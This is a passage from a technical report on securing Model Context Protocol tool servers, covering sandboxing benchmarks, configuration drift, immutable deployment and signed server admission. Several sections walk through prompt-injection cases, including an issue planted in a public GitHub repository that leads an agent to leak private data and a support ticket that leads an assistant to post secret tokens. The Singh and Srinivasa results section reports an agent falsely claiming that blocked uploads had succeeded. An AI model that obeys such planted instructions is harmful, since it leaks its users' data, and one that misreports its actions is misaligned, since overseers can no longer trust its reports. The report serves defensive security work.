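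Protections that examine the messages between the AI application and its servers did badly in a different benchmark. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 kinds of attack, 15 times each, on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor. It tried two such protections on 11 of the attacks, and the protections' average success rate was below 30%. The attacks differed from AgentBound's, so the two results can't be compared directly. The basic prompt injection never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor. Much therefore depends on the host application and its model for attacks that isolation doesn't address.

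### Overhead and two design limits

Bühler and colleagues measured the startup time of five servers, averaged over five runs, on a MacBook Pro (M3 Pro processor, 36 gigabytes of memory) and a Debian 12 virtual machine (16 cores, 32 gigabytes). The sandbox added between 89 and 433 milliseconds to startup, and more than 150 in nine of the ten cases. Once a server was running, reading or writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 on Debian, a delay far shorter than a call to a language model.

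AgentBound downloads and installs packages inside the container at launch. The startup figures leave out this time, so a real start may take considerably longer.

This order also creates a security gap, because the container's startup script installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, the public Python registry, before it applies the network rules. Packages can run their own code during installation. Docker normally sets up mounts and environment variables when it creates the container, so a malicious package could probably read the project folder and the token and send them anywhere before the firewall is in place. Installing the package while building the image, without the folder or the token, would avoid this.

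The other limit is that the firewall filters traffic by IP address. The startup script looks up each permitted host name only once, so if the issue tracker moves to a new address during a long session, the example server loses its connection until it restarts. The script also needs an administrative capability to change firewall rules inside the container, and it must drop that capability before it starts the server. Otherwise, a hijacked server could delete the rules.

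### The GitHub MCP server

The redirected payment is an example of misuse within granted rights, in which an attacker gets a server to do something harmful that its permissions allow. The best-known case involves GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has given the server access to all their repositories, both public and private.

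1. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository, which anyone on GitHub can do. The issue contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in that repository.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue, follows the instructions and fetches data from the private repositories.
4. The agent puts the data into a pull request, a proposed code change, in the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

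In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, published the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

A container or virtual machine would have made no difference, because the server opened no local file it shouldn't have, ran no foreign code and contacted only GitHub. Invariant Labs says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching the server alone.

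Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The example server would meet all three conditions if the project contained files written by strangers and outsiders could read its tickets. Removing any one condition stops this kind of leak, which is why making the tracker project private helps so much.

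The simplest defense for GitHub is a token that covers only the public repository. An attacker could still hijack the agent, but the agent would have no private data to publish. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for many agents and proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository. The company sells the software that enforces this rule, but the rule is sound because the attack requires access to two repositories.

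GitHub has since added its own protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. That scan would not have caught a salary or a relocation plan. In December, GitHub (2025) added a way to enable only selected tools and a lockdown mode, which restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories. But some projects want an agent to read bug reports from strangers. In its documentation, GitHub tells developers to turn lockdown off for automated workflows that process content from all users, so the projects most exposed to this attack can't use the protection.

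### Database credentials with too many rights

Databases have the same problem. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 case involving Supabase, a database service. An attacker wrote instructions into a support ticket. When a developer asked an AI assistant to show the latest ticket, the assistant followed the instructions, read a table of secret tokens and posted its contents in the ticket, where the attacker could see them. The company's support staff had no access to that table, but the assistant's connection used a credential that bypasses the database's access rules.

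Database credentials with more rights than the server needs are common. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the database rights specified in the setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers with the operations in their code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified more rights than the code needed. Forty-seven specified full administrative rights, though 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. The comparison leaves out queries configured only at runtime, so some of the 207 may use the extra rights.

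In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave an administrator's credential to a server meant only for reading reports. Malicious text in the agent's context led the server to delete a table of user names and email addresses, and the database accepted the command as valid.

Ma and colleagues assign each server process a maximum level of access: read-only, write or administer. A check on the host inspects each command before it reaches the database and blocks any that exceeds the limit. This added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. A read-only limit would have prevented the deletion. In the Supabase case, it would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens to the ticket through the database, but not from reading them, because the check doesn't control which tables a server may read. A separate database account with few rights can prevent both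 the reading and the posting, and Ma and colleagues call it a strong baseline. They designed their system for the many installations where several servers share one account.

### An agent in a container with real privileges

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how often prompt injection leads an agent to misuse rights it has. They ran ten existing MCP servers in a container. Together the servers provided 122 tools for cloud machines, databases, email, files and similar services. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible-sounding reason. They inserted five randomly chosen malicious requests, one at a time, into each ordinary request, which gave 500 attacks for each combination of model and way of working.

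| Model | Choosing each step as it goes | Following a plan made in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average attack success | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The average over all the attacks was 84.8%. The container kept damage away from the researchers' machine and let them restore the servers quickly, but it didn't prevent the attacks, because they all used tools the agent was allowed to use. Zhang and colleagues tested no additional defences. The models they tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But a container still can't distinguish a database deletion the user wants from one the attacker wants.

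### Opening a sandbox for one upload

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a strict sandbox that had to let one kind of request out, using a small set of tasks and then a larger one. A coding agent sent status reports to an approved service, and in some runs a planted instruction told it to include a secret. The researchers checked what arrived at the service and which files had changed, without relying on the security software's logs.

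| Protection | Harmful attack runs, small set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate runs completed, small set | Legitimate runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Check on each proposed tool call | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a relay to approved destinations | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
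| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

The closed sandbox stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate upload. The relay allowed uploads again but also let some of the leaks through, because it checked each request's destination but not its contents. The search for secret lines caught most of these leaks. It missed two runs in which the agent sent the secret's value without the variable name that preceded it in the file.

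In another test, the relay accepted only one fixed public message in a few exact forms. This blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. After each refusal, the agent falsely reported that the upload had succeeded. A more tolerant version of the rule accepted the two harmless uploads and still refused the attacks. These tests used one small local model and only a few runs. The method also requires a message specified in advance. A ticket about a failing test is free text, so the example server couldn't use this method.

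*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) reached the same limit with a much more elaborate system for coding agents. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several designs. A list of permitted tools let 66 succeed. Adding a sandbox for the agent's commands, similar to those in current products, still let 56 succeed, partly because the sandbox didn't confine the agent itself and allowed commands to read the whole disk. In Commey's own design, every file access, program start and network request goes through a broker outside the sandbox. Against this design, two attacks succeeded and 14 waited for a person's decision. Both successful attacks sent a secret key to a permitted address, one encoded and the other split between two requests. The design also interfered with normal work, allowing 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows to finish.

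Keeping sensitive text away from the model can prevent this kind of leak. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested sealed reads, in which a tool returns a reference to the data instead of the data itself. The model can pass the reference to another tool, and the system checks whether that destination may receive the contents. In the tests, sealed reads blocked every leak of this kind without disrupting unrelated work. They work for moving a file, as long as the model has no other way to see the text. But with the example server, the model has to read the test log to describe the failure, and it can then put anything it has read in a ticket.

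## How configuration drift gives privileges back

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with newly approved permissions. In daily use, a server's configuration changes as its author publishes new versions, the developer edits the start command to get something working, and the host application updates itself. Configuration drift is the growing difference between the approved configuration and the running one. It can remove the restrictions that protect the laptop from the example server.

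*RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in cloud systems, describes two ways drift starts. Bugs during setup can create a resource with missing or wrong settings without reporting an error. Later, manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency work change settings outside the normal process. These differences add up over time.

### Approved access, access in effect and the surplus

Let A be the set of rights that somebody approved for a server, and E(t) the set of rights in effect at time t. Each element names a program, an action and an object, for example "version 1.4 of the ticket server may read the project folder". The surplus is then

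```
surplus(t) = E(t) − A
```

which is everything the server can do at time t that nobody approved. The opposite difference, A − E(t), contains the rights that somebody approved but the server doesn't have.

Under the minimum policy for the example server, A contains the rights to read the project folder except its key files, write to `/tmp`, and create tickets in project 42. On the first day, E equals A, so the surplus is empty. If someone later mounts the whole home folder, the surplus contains read access to the SSH keys, the browser data and every other project.

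The program's version belongs in each element because people approve a server based on the code they have seen, or at least on its reputation so far. If the server updates itself to version 1.5, nothing the new version can do is in A until somebody approves it, even if the mounts and the token are unchanged. Without the version, the model would miss the best-known real attack.

A server can have excessive rights without drift. Most of the database servers that Ma and colleagues examined came with setup instructions that specified more rights than necessary. A user who follows such instructions has approved the extra rights, so comparing E with A shows no surplus. The comparison is impossible if nobody recorded A, which is usual for servers installed with a single npx command.

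### Why surplus permissions stay

A surplus permission is harder to notice than a missing one because it causes no errors. If the example server loses its mount, `read_file` returns an error at the next call, and the developer probably fixes it the same day. If the whole home folder is mounted, the server still reads the test log and posts the ticket, and no error alerts the developer that it can also read the SSH keys.

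Access tends to grow even if configuration changes add and remove rights equally often, because people restore missing rights but don't notice extra ones. Repairs can make this worse, because the quickest way for a developer to test a permission error is to grant far more access than the tool needs.

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) reports on interviews at a major cloud provider, where engineers were supposed to make all changes through configuration code. They changed the running system directly during an incident, because they needed the fix at once, and when tuning performance, because writing and deploying code for every trial takes much longer than clicking a button. Drift arose when nobody copied the result back into the code. The paper calls these changes valid, so the right response to a surplus is sometimes to approve it and update A.

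### Six routes to a surplus

Debugging is probably the most familiar cause of this drift. Suppose tickets stop arriving and the developer suspects the proxy. To rule it out, they move the container to Docker's default network, remove the proxy setting and put the real token in `TRACKER_TOKEN`. Tickets still don't arrive, because the tracker itself is down. When it recovers an hour later, the developer goes back to other work without reverting the changes, so the server still has the real token and can contact any internet address.

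A developer may also widen a mount to meet an equally reasonable need. Suppose the test suite starts writing its logs to a folder next to the project, and the developer mounts the parent folder instead of adding a second mount. Later the logs move back into the project, but the server can still read everything in the parent folder.

Code can also change without any edit on the developer's machine. If the start command names an npm package without a version, or specifies the latest one, a later start can run different code. Similarly, whoever controls an image's repository can move a tag such as `stable` to other contents, which the next machine to download the image will get. Using a digest instead of a tag, as the example's start command does, prevents this.

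An old tag can also become dangerous again. A'râbi (2026), in *Docker Security Dispatch*, describes two GitHub Actions (reusable steps for automated builds) that GitHub disabled in May 2026 after an attack compromised them. They became available again in September with the malicious tags intact. A build that still referred to one of those tags could have run the malicious code again, even though nobody had edited the build or published a new release.

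A tool server can gain tools after the user has approved it. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, write that almost all host applications enable new tools automatically. In their example, a remote server adds a `delete_repository` tool in an update, and agents can then use it without the user's knowledge. The NSA also warns that a trusted server can often gain capabilities or access to data without a new approval.

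If an update added a `delete_ticket` tool to the example server, the process would have the same access as before, because the token determines whether it can delete tickets. But an attacker who relies on prompt injection can use only the tools the server exposes, so the update could give them a way to delete tickets. The tracker would reject the deletion if the token could only create tickets, which is another reason to limit the token's permissions.

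Token permissions accumulate at the service, outside the container. For example, the developer might add a permission in the tracker's settings so the assistant can close tickets, then drop the idea but leave the permission in place. Replacing the token helps only if someone also revokes the old one. *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions* (Hou et al., 2025) points to cases in which old login tokens for services such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud stayed valid after the privileges behind them had been revoked. *MCIP* (2025) adds that systems often have no step for revoking a privilege when a program or session ends.

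The last way drift can give privileges back is through a change in how the host application or runtime handles the same settings. Docker Sandboxes blocks outgoing ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, which a program can also use to send data. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) explains that Docker applied this block only when it created a network. When the Docker daemon restarted, it rebuilt existing networks from disk without the block, so a sandbox that survived the restart could send ICMP traffic to any host.

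Only the debugging exception and the widened mount show up in the developer's own configuration. The other routes can leave the approved start command unchanged.

### postmark-mcp: one added line

The npm package postmark-mcp was a tool server that let an AI application send email through Postmark, a service that delivers email for other companies' software. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an address at the domain giftshop.club in the BCC field of every outgoing message, so the package's author received a hidden copy of each email, including any password resets and invoices. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to September 17, 2025.

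The package was an impersonation. Postmark stated that it had no involvement and had never published its own tool server on npm before the incident. Koi found that the author had taken the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and published it on npm under the same name. When Koi asked the author for an explanation, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations but didn't protect users who already had the package. On September 26, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed it as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards.

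Errico and colleagues note that the attack reached users whose setup always ran the latest version, which is common practice. These users changed nothing, and the server needed no new folder, network address or token because it already had permission to send email. If A listed only kinds of access, the surplus would have been empty while the emails leaked. If each element also includes the version, everything version 1.0.16 could do was surplus.

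An ordinary container or virtual machine would not have stopped the copies, because they went out through Postmark's service, which the server had to contact to work. Users who had pinned the version at 1.0.15 would have been safe until they chose to update.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi's guess is about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If both download figures are right, nearly all the downloads happened within about a week. That left little time for the package to become an established part of developers' daily work, which is how Koi describes it. Download counts also include automated systems, so the number of affected organisations may be well below 300.

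### Cursor: the approved name and the changed command

Cursor reads tool server entries from a file in the project folder. Each entry has a name, a command and a list of arguments. When a project contains a new entry, Cursor asks the user to approve it. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor remembered only the entry's name after approval. They call the attack that exploits this MCPoison.

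1. An attacker with write access to a shared code repository adds an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which only prints text.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name and replaces the command.
4. The colleague downloads the latest changes or reopens Cursor, and the new command runs without a prompt.

In their demonstration, the new command opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it. Cursor started it again each time the victim opened the project, so the attacker kept access.

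MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. It also describes a second way to carry out the attack, in which someone who can already write files on the victim's machine edits the entry there. A confined tool server with a writable project folder could do this too if the user had already approved an entry in that project.

This flaw is a particular problem for developers who run tool servers in containers, because the command sets the container's restrictions. If the example server's entry were in a shared project file, an attacker could replace `docker run` and all its flags with an ordinary program. That program would run directly on the laptop with all the developer's rights, instead of in a container.

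Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the problem, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt. Users who see many prompts may approve them without reading, but this is still much better than the old behaviour, which didn't prompt them about changes at all.

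### Docker Sandboxes: the approved key and the changed destination

CVE-2026-136998, the Docker Sandboxes flaw that let an updated kit redirect a developer's API key, followed the same pattern. The Hacker News traces it to the consent system that Docker added in version 0.43.0, on September 15, 2026. When a kit sent a request, the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not which domains the approval covered.

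Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs tested this with a dummy key. He first approved a kit whose only destination was `api.anthropic.com`, then replaced it, at the same location, with a version that named his own test server. When he next created a sandbox, no prompt appeared and the proxy delivered the key to the test server in readable form.

A malicious version could also add its server to the sandbox's outbound allowlist without prompting the user. The allowlist and the broker are supposed to be separate protections, but here an attacker could change both by editing one kit. Docker stored the approval on the host, so it survived when Kennedy deleted the sandbox, and starting again with a clean virtual machine would not have removed it.

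According to Docker's description of the flaw, the attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then launched the modified kit. A kit could not impersonate one of Docker's built-in agents, and the consent prompt defaulted to refusal. But an attacker who obtained a key could do damage well beyond one sandbox. Keys stored in Docker Sandboxes are available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer chooses otherwise, and a typical developer's GitHub token can be used to change their repositories.

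Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, use the same mechanism, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic. He rated the severity 8.2 out of 10 on the older version of the standard scale and 6.9 on the newer one. Docker rated it 5.6 on the newer version because it didn't count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. Kennedy's score seems more useful to developers, since access to that account is the reason to steal the key.

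Version 0.55.0 sends keys only to approved destinations. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they notice anything suspicious.

### Accidents and attacks through the same gap

| Case | Accidental or deliberate | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Deliberate, against real users | The package's name | Its code |
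| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Deliberate, in a researchers' demonstration | The entry's name | The command |
| Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998 | Deliberate, in a researcher's test | The service's name and the kit's location | The key's destination |
| Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-12539 | Accidental, after a restart | The sandbox and its settings | The block on ICMP |

In the three deliberate cases, someone exploited a gap that also lets well-intentioned changes through unnoticed. A colleague who finds containers slow could replace `docker run` with `npx` in the shared Cursor file, and everyone who had approved the old entry would run the server outside a container without seeing a new prompt. If a legitimate kit's author had moved to a new web address, Docker would have sent keys there too.

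Some writers use the term "configuration drift" only for attacks. *MCIP* defines it as an attack in which a malicious server with write access to local configuration files gradually changes the MCP settings until they differ greatly from the original.

A low rate of accidental drift is not evidence that a deliberate change is unlikely. Accidental drift grows with the number of changes people make, and much of it exposes nothing that anyone is looking for. An attacker chooses the most valuable permission and the best moment, and may need only one change.

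*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or contents, so trust depends on the server's web address or its path on the machine. Each host application has to check for itself whether an approved server has changed, as Cursor now does for its entries.

### What field data exist

No published study appears to measure how often tool servers end up with more access than anyone approved. The closest evidence is about changes in what servers advertise.

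In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address at some point, and 40.6% had made a silent change, which altered the meaning or destination but kept the same identifiers. 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. MCP doesn't tell existing users about such a move.

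These figures show how unstable the supply is, but they don't measure the rate of privilege drift. A rewritten description counts as a silent change even if the code is identical, and a server can move to a new host just because its owner switched providers. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the count misses many changes, such as a server adding a tool that deletes files.

Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding in a code scan. But only 56% of the findings in a sample Kraishan checked by hand were real, which weakens this evidence. Project size may also explain part of the link, since larger code bases had more findings and may change more often.

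Two other studies cover parts of the question. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined successive versions of 515 servers and found that updates add, replace and remove tools, and also reword descriptions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed registry descriptions for 89 days but noted that nobody has measured how often the tools on running servers need to be re-scanned.

*Demo* (2026), which presents a drift detection tool called tfdrift, cites industry data suggesting that two-thirds of organisations see measurable drift in their computing infrastructure every week. That figure covers all kinds of settings on all kinds of systems, and most of those settings have nothing to do with permissions.

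### An illustration with 40 servers

No measured rate exists, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company runs 40 tool servers, each server changes once a week, and 2% of changes leave one surplus permission behind. The servers would gain 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 surplus permissions a week, or about 42 a year.

Now suppose the company also rebuilds every server from its approved configuration once a month, which removes whatever has accumulated.

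| Time since the start | Surplus permissions without rebuilding | Surplus permissions with monthly rebuilding, just before the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 41.6 | 3.5 |

With monthly rebuilding, surplus permissions peak at 3 or 4 in an average month. Averaged over the year, about 21 are in effect without rebuilding and fewer than 2 with it. The peak is proportional to the time between rebuilds, so weekly rebuilding would keep it below 1. These are expected values, and actual counts this small can differ considerably from them by chance. If changes go wrong independently of each other, the worst of the twelve months would probably end with 6 to 8 surplus permissions.

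At the same rate, a single developer with only the example server would gain about one surplus permission a year. That permission could be the mount that exposes the SSH keys. The count treats such a mount the same as access to one extra log file, so it is a poor measure of the damage an attacker could do.

The calculation assumes that each surplus permission is new and goes unnoticed until the next rebuild. It also assumes that the approved configuration is correct and specifies exact package versions. A rebuild that fetched the latest packages in late September 2025 could have installed the malicious postmark-mcp instead of removing it.

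The least realistic assumption is that a rebuild removes every surplus permission. A rebuild can't narrow a token's permissions at the issue tracker, and it would not have removed the approvals that Docker Sandboxes stored on the host. If a quarter of the surplus permissions were in places a rebuild can't reach, about 10 would still accumulate over the year. Just before the last monthly rebuild, the total surplus would be about 13.

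## Immutable deployment: replacing tool servers instead of changing them

The monthly rebuild in the 40-server illustration is a simple form of immutable deployment, the practice of replacing a running system with a newly built one instead of changing it in place. If the example server needs a new library, the developer builds a new image that includes it, starts a container from that image and deletes the old container, rather than opening a shell in the old container and installing the library there. Deleting the old container also removes anything someone changed inside it.

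### Origins

System administrators debated this problem long before containers became common. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) distinguishes divergent, convergent and congruent machines. Divergent machines drift from their intended configuration, often because people change them by hand. On convergent machines, a tool keeps correcting certain files, but the rest of the disk can still differ. Congruent machines match a complete description of what should be on the disk. To test for congruence, the paper suggests asking how a company would rebuild its oldest and most complex machine. If the company could replay years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended, and needed backups only for user data, its machines are probably congruent.

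Traugott and Brown achieved this by making the same changes in the same order on every machine, not by replacing the machine for each change. But they recommended rebuilding any machine that deviated from its description. They treated every deviation like a security breach because nobody can be sure which files a stray change has damaged.

Cloud computing later made it cheap to discard a machine and start another. *Immutable Server* (2013), an entry on software author Martin Fowler's website, describes a server that nobody modifies after deployment and credits the term to Ben Butler-Cole of the consultancy Thoughtworks. It argues that no configuration tool can manage everything on a server, so the unmanaged parts drift, and that rebuilding from a base image resets them all.

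Ten days later, the developer Chad Fowler made a similar case in *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013). He complained that people make quick fixes during outages and promise to copy them into the official configuration later. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits this essay with the term "immutable infrastructure". Neither text includes measurements, and Fowler's company had been moving to the practice for only four months.

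### From source code to a running container

The developer keeps the example server's code in a repository with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every library. A short Dockerfile turns them into an image:

```
FROM node:24-slim@sha256:<digest of the base image>
WORKDIR /app
COPY package.json package-lock.json ./
RUN npm ci --omit=dev --ignore-scripts
COPY server.js ./
CMD ["node", "server.js"]
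```

`npm ci` installs only what the lock file lists and fails if a download doesn't match its hash. `--ignore-scripts` prevents packages from running their own code during installation, although a few packages need to. The build machine has neither the project folder nor the tracker token.

The rest of the process goes as follows.

1. The build tool creates the image from a commit that someone has reviewed, calculates its digest and uploads it to a registry.
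2. A scanner lists the image's components, such as Node.js, the libraries and the operating system packages. The usual name for this list is a software bill of materials (SBOM).
3. A signing tool such as Cosign signs the digest with the developer's or company's key.
4. Before the server starts, an admission check verifies the signature and looks for known serious flaws in the listed components.
5. The container starts with the restrictive command described earlier, which names the digest and makes the root filesystem read-only.
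6. To release version 1.5, the developer repeats the process and puts the new digest in the start command.
7. If version 1.5 fails, they put the old digest back.

A signature proves who approved a digest but doesn't prove that the code is harmless. If the signing key is on the build machine, an attacker who takes over that machine can sign anything.

The admission check is easier to enforce in a Kubernetes cluster than on a laptop. A cluster can refuse every container that fails the check. On a laptop, Docker by default only checks that the downloaded files match the digest. A wrapper script can also check the signature, but anyone who can edit the start command can remove the script.

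A local server like this one is easy to replace. The host application starts a fresh container each time it launches, so the new version runs after the next restart. Until then, the old version keeps running, even if the developer leaves the host application open for three weeks.

Rollback is fast because the old image still exists and nobody has to work out which edits to reverse. But it doesn't remove tickets that the new version has already posted, and it brings back any flaw that the new version fixed. Because the old image's signature is still valid, an attacker could redeploy a vulnerable version without forging anything, so the admission check should keep a list of withdrawn digests and reject them.

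### What one changed byte does to the digest

A digest is normally a SHA-256 hash, a number of 64 hexadecimal digits that anyone can calculate from a file. A tiny change to the input produces an unrelated result:

| Input | First 16 digits of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `hello` | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e` |
| `Hello` | `185f8db32271fe25` |

An image consists of layers, each an archive of files with its own digest. A document called the manifest lists these digests, and the manifest's hash is the image's digest. If an attacker changes one byte in `server.js`, the digest of the layer containing that file changes, so the manifest and the image's digest change too. To keep the image's digest the same, the attacker would have to find different contents with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

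However, a new digest doesn't necessarily mean new code. Two builds of the same source usually have different digests, because archives record details such as when each file was created. Some projects remove these differences so that outsiders can rebuild the image and compare digests, but most don't.

A tag can move from one digest to another. *How to Fix PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619)* (A'râbi, 2026) gives an example from the day the PHP project fixed two critical flaws. Three of the general tags for the official PHP images already pointed to fixed versions, but `php:8.2-fpm` still pointed to the vulnerable 8.2.34. Even a tag with a full version number, such as `php:8.5.12-fpm`, gets a new digest whenever the publisher updates the image's operating system files. Two developers who download it a week apart may therefore run different files.

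A digest also doesn't cover code that the server downloads after it starts. Some images contain little more than an `npx` command that fetches the latest version of a package at every launch. Such an image can run a dozen different versions of the server in a year without its digest changing. In the example's container, the download would fail because the server can contact only the issue tracker.

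### Replacing remote servers without protocol sessions

A remote server is harder to replace because other people may be using it when the old instance stops. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol made this worse. The server could answer a client's first request, `initialize`, with a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. This tied the client to the instance that issued the ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators needed a load balancer (a program that distributes requests among instances) that kept each client on the right instance, and a shared session store. Without the shared store, replacing an instance meant waiting for its sessions to end or cutting them off.

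The revision of July 28, 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any instance can answer it. If the example server ran remotely, a request to create a ticket would look roughly like this:

```
POST /tickets HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example
Mcp-Name: post_ticket
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
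 "params":{"name":"post_ticket",
           "arguments":{"title":"Login test fails"},
           "_meta":{ <client details> }}}
```

The operator can start version 1.5 next to version 1.4 and send it a small share of the requests. If nothing goes wrong, they send the remaining requests to version 1.5 and stop version 1.4 once it has answered the requests it already had. Servers that still accept clients on the older protocol version need the old arrangement for those clients.

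Applications may still have to remember things between calls. Suppose the ticket server let the model write a ticket in several steps. A `create_draft` tool would return an identifier such as `draft_381`, and the model would pass it to the next tool as an ordinary argument. The draft should be in a database that all the instances share, because a draft in one instance's memory would be lost when the operator replaced that instance. The model can read these identifiers, and prompt injection could make it send the identifier of someone else's draft, so the server has to check on every call that the user owns the draft.

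A server that needs an answer from the user in the middle of a call now returns its question with a field called `requestState`. The client sends this field back with the answer, and any instance can continue from there. In the published Model Context Protocol example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the field contains a step number and the file names in Base64, which anyone can read and rewrite. A real server should sign the field, or a client could change the list of files after the user has agreed. Version 1.5 must also read a field that version 1.4 wrote just before the switch.

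Clients can now keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server sets, so after the server is replaced, they may go on offering a removed tool until their copy expires. An operator who withdraws a dangerous tool should therefore make sure that the server rejects calls to it, as well as removing it from the list.

### A signed document for servers that nobody can inspect

The developer can check the digest of an image they download, but a remote server runs on someone else's machine and gives them nothing to check. In May 2026, Alfredo Metere of Enclawed, a company that makes a security-focused gateway for AI agents, proposed a partial answer. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, has each server publish a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document names the server, its publisher, its version and its clearance, which is the most sensitive class of data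 it may handle. The host application keeps its own list of trusted keys, locked at startup, and refuses the server at the first of these checks that fails:

1. The document describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the key that made it.
3. The key is on the host's list.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The host allows this key to vouch for the clearance in the document.
6. The signature matches the document.
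7. The clearance is high enough for the data involved.
8. If the document lists web hosts, the server is at one of them.

Even after a server passes these checks, the host allows calls only to the tools on that server's permitted list and refuses any others before sending anything. If an update added `delete_ticket` to a remote ticket server, the model couldn't use it until somebody put it on the list. This blocks one way that drift can restore access, although an existing tool could still change its behaviour under the same name.

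Metere tested the checks with attacks that a small language model generated, including 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected all of them. These totals make the test look harder than it was, because the host accepts only exact tool names and the model had no trusted key to sign with. A smaller set of tests was more useful because it showed that an earlier version of the software accepted a valid document copied to a different server, which is why the eighth check exists.

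The main weakness is that the document contains a version number but no digest of the running code. An operator, or an attacker who has taken over the server, can change the code and keep publishing the same document. Metere says the check is valid only at the moment of connection and leaves later changes to separate monitoring software. There is also no way yet to revoke a single document.

Adoption is also a problem because public servers don't publish these documents. For Google's Gmail server, Enclawed relies on a description that it signs itself. One of the two proposed ways to deliver the document used the `initialize` reply, which the July revision removed. When the paper appeared, Metere had not yet submitted the proposal to the protocol's maintainers. The list of permitted tools seems the most useful part for now, and a host application can adopt it without waiting for a standard.

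### Hosts that also get replaced

A container with a fixed digest can run on a machine whose configuration has been drifting for years. Someone may have turned off user namespaces in Docker's settings, opened the daemon to the network or postponed kernel updates. Immutable operating systems apply the same method to the host.

| System | Intended for | How it limits changes | How it updates and rolls back |
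|---|---|---|---|
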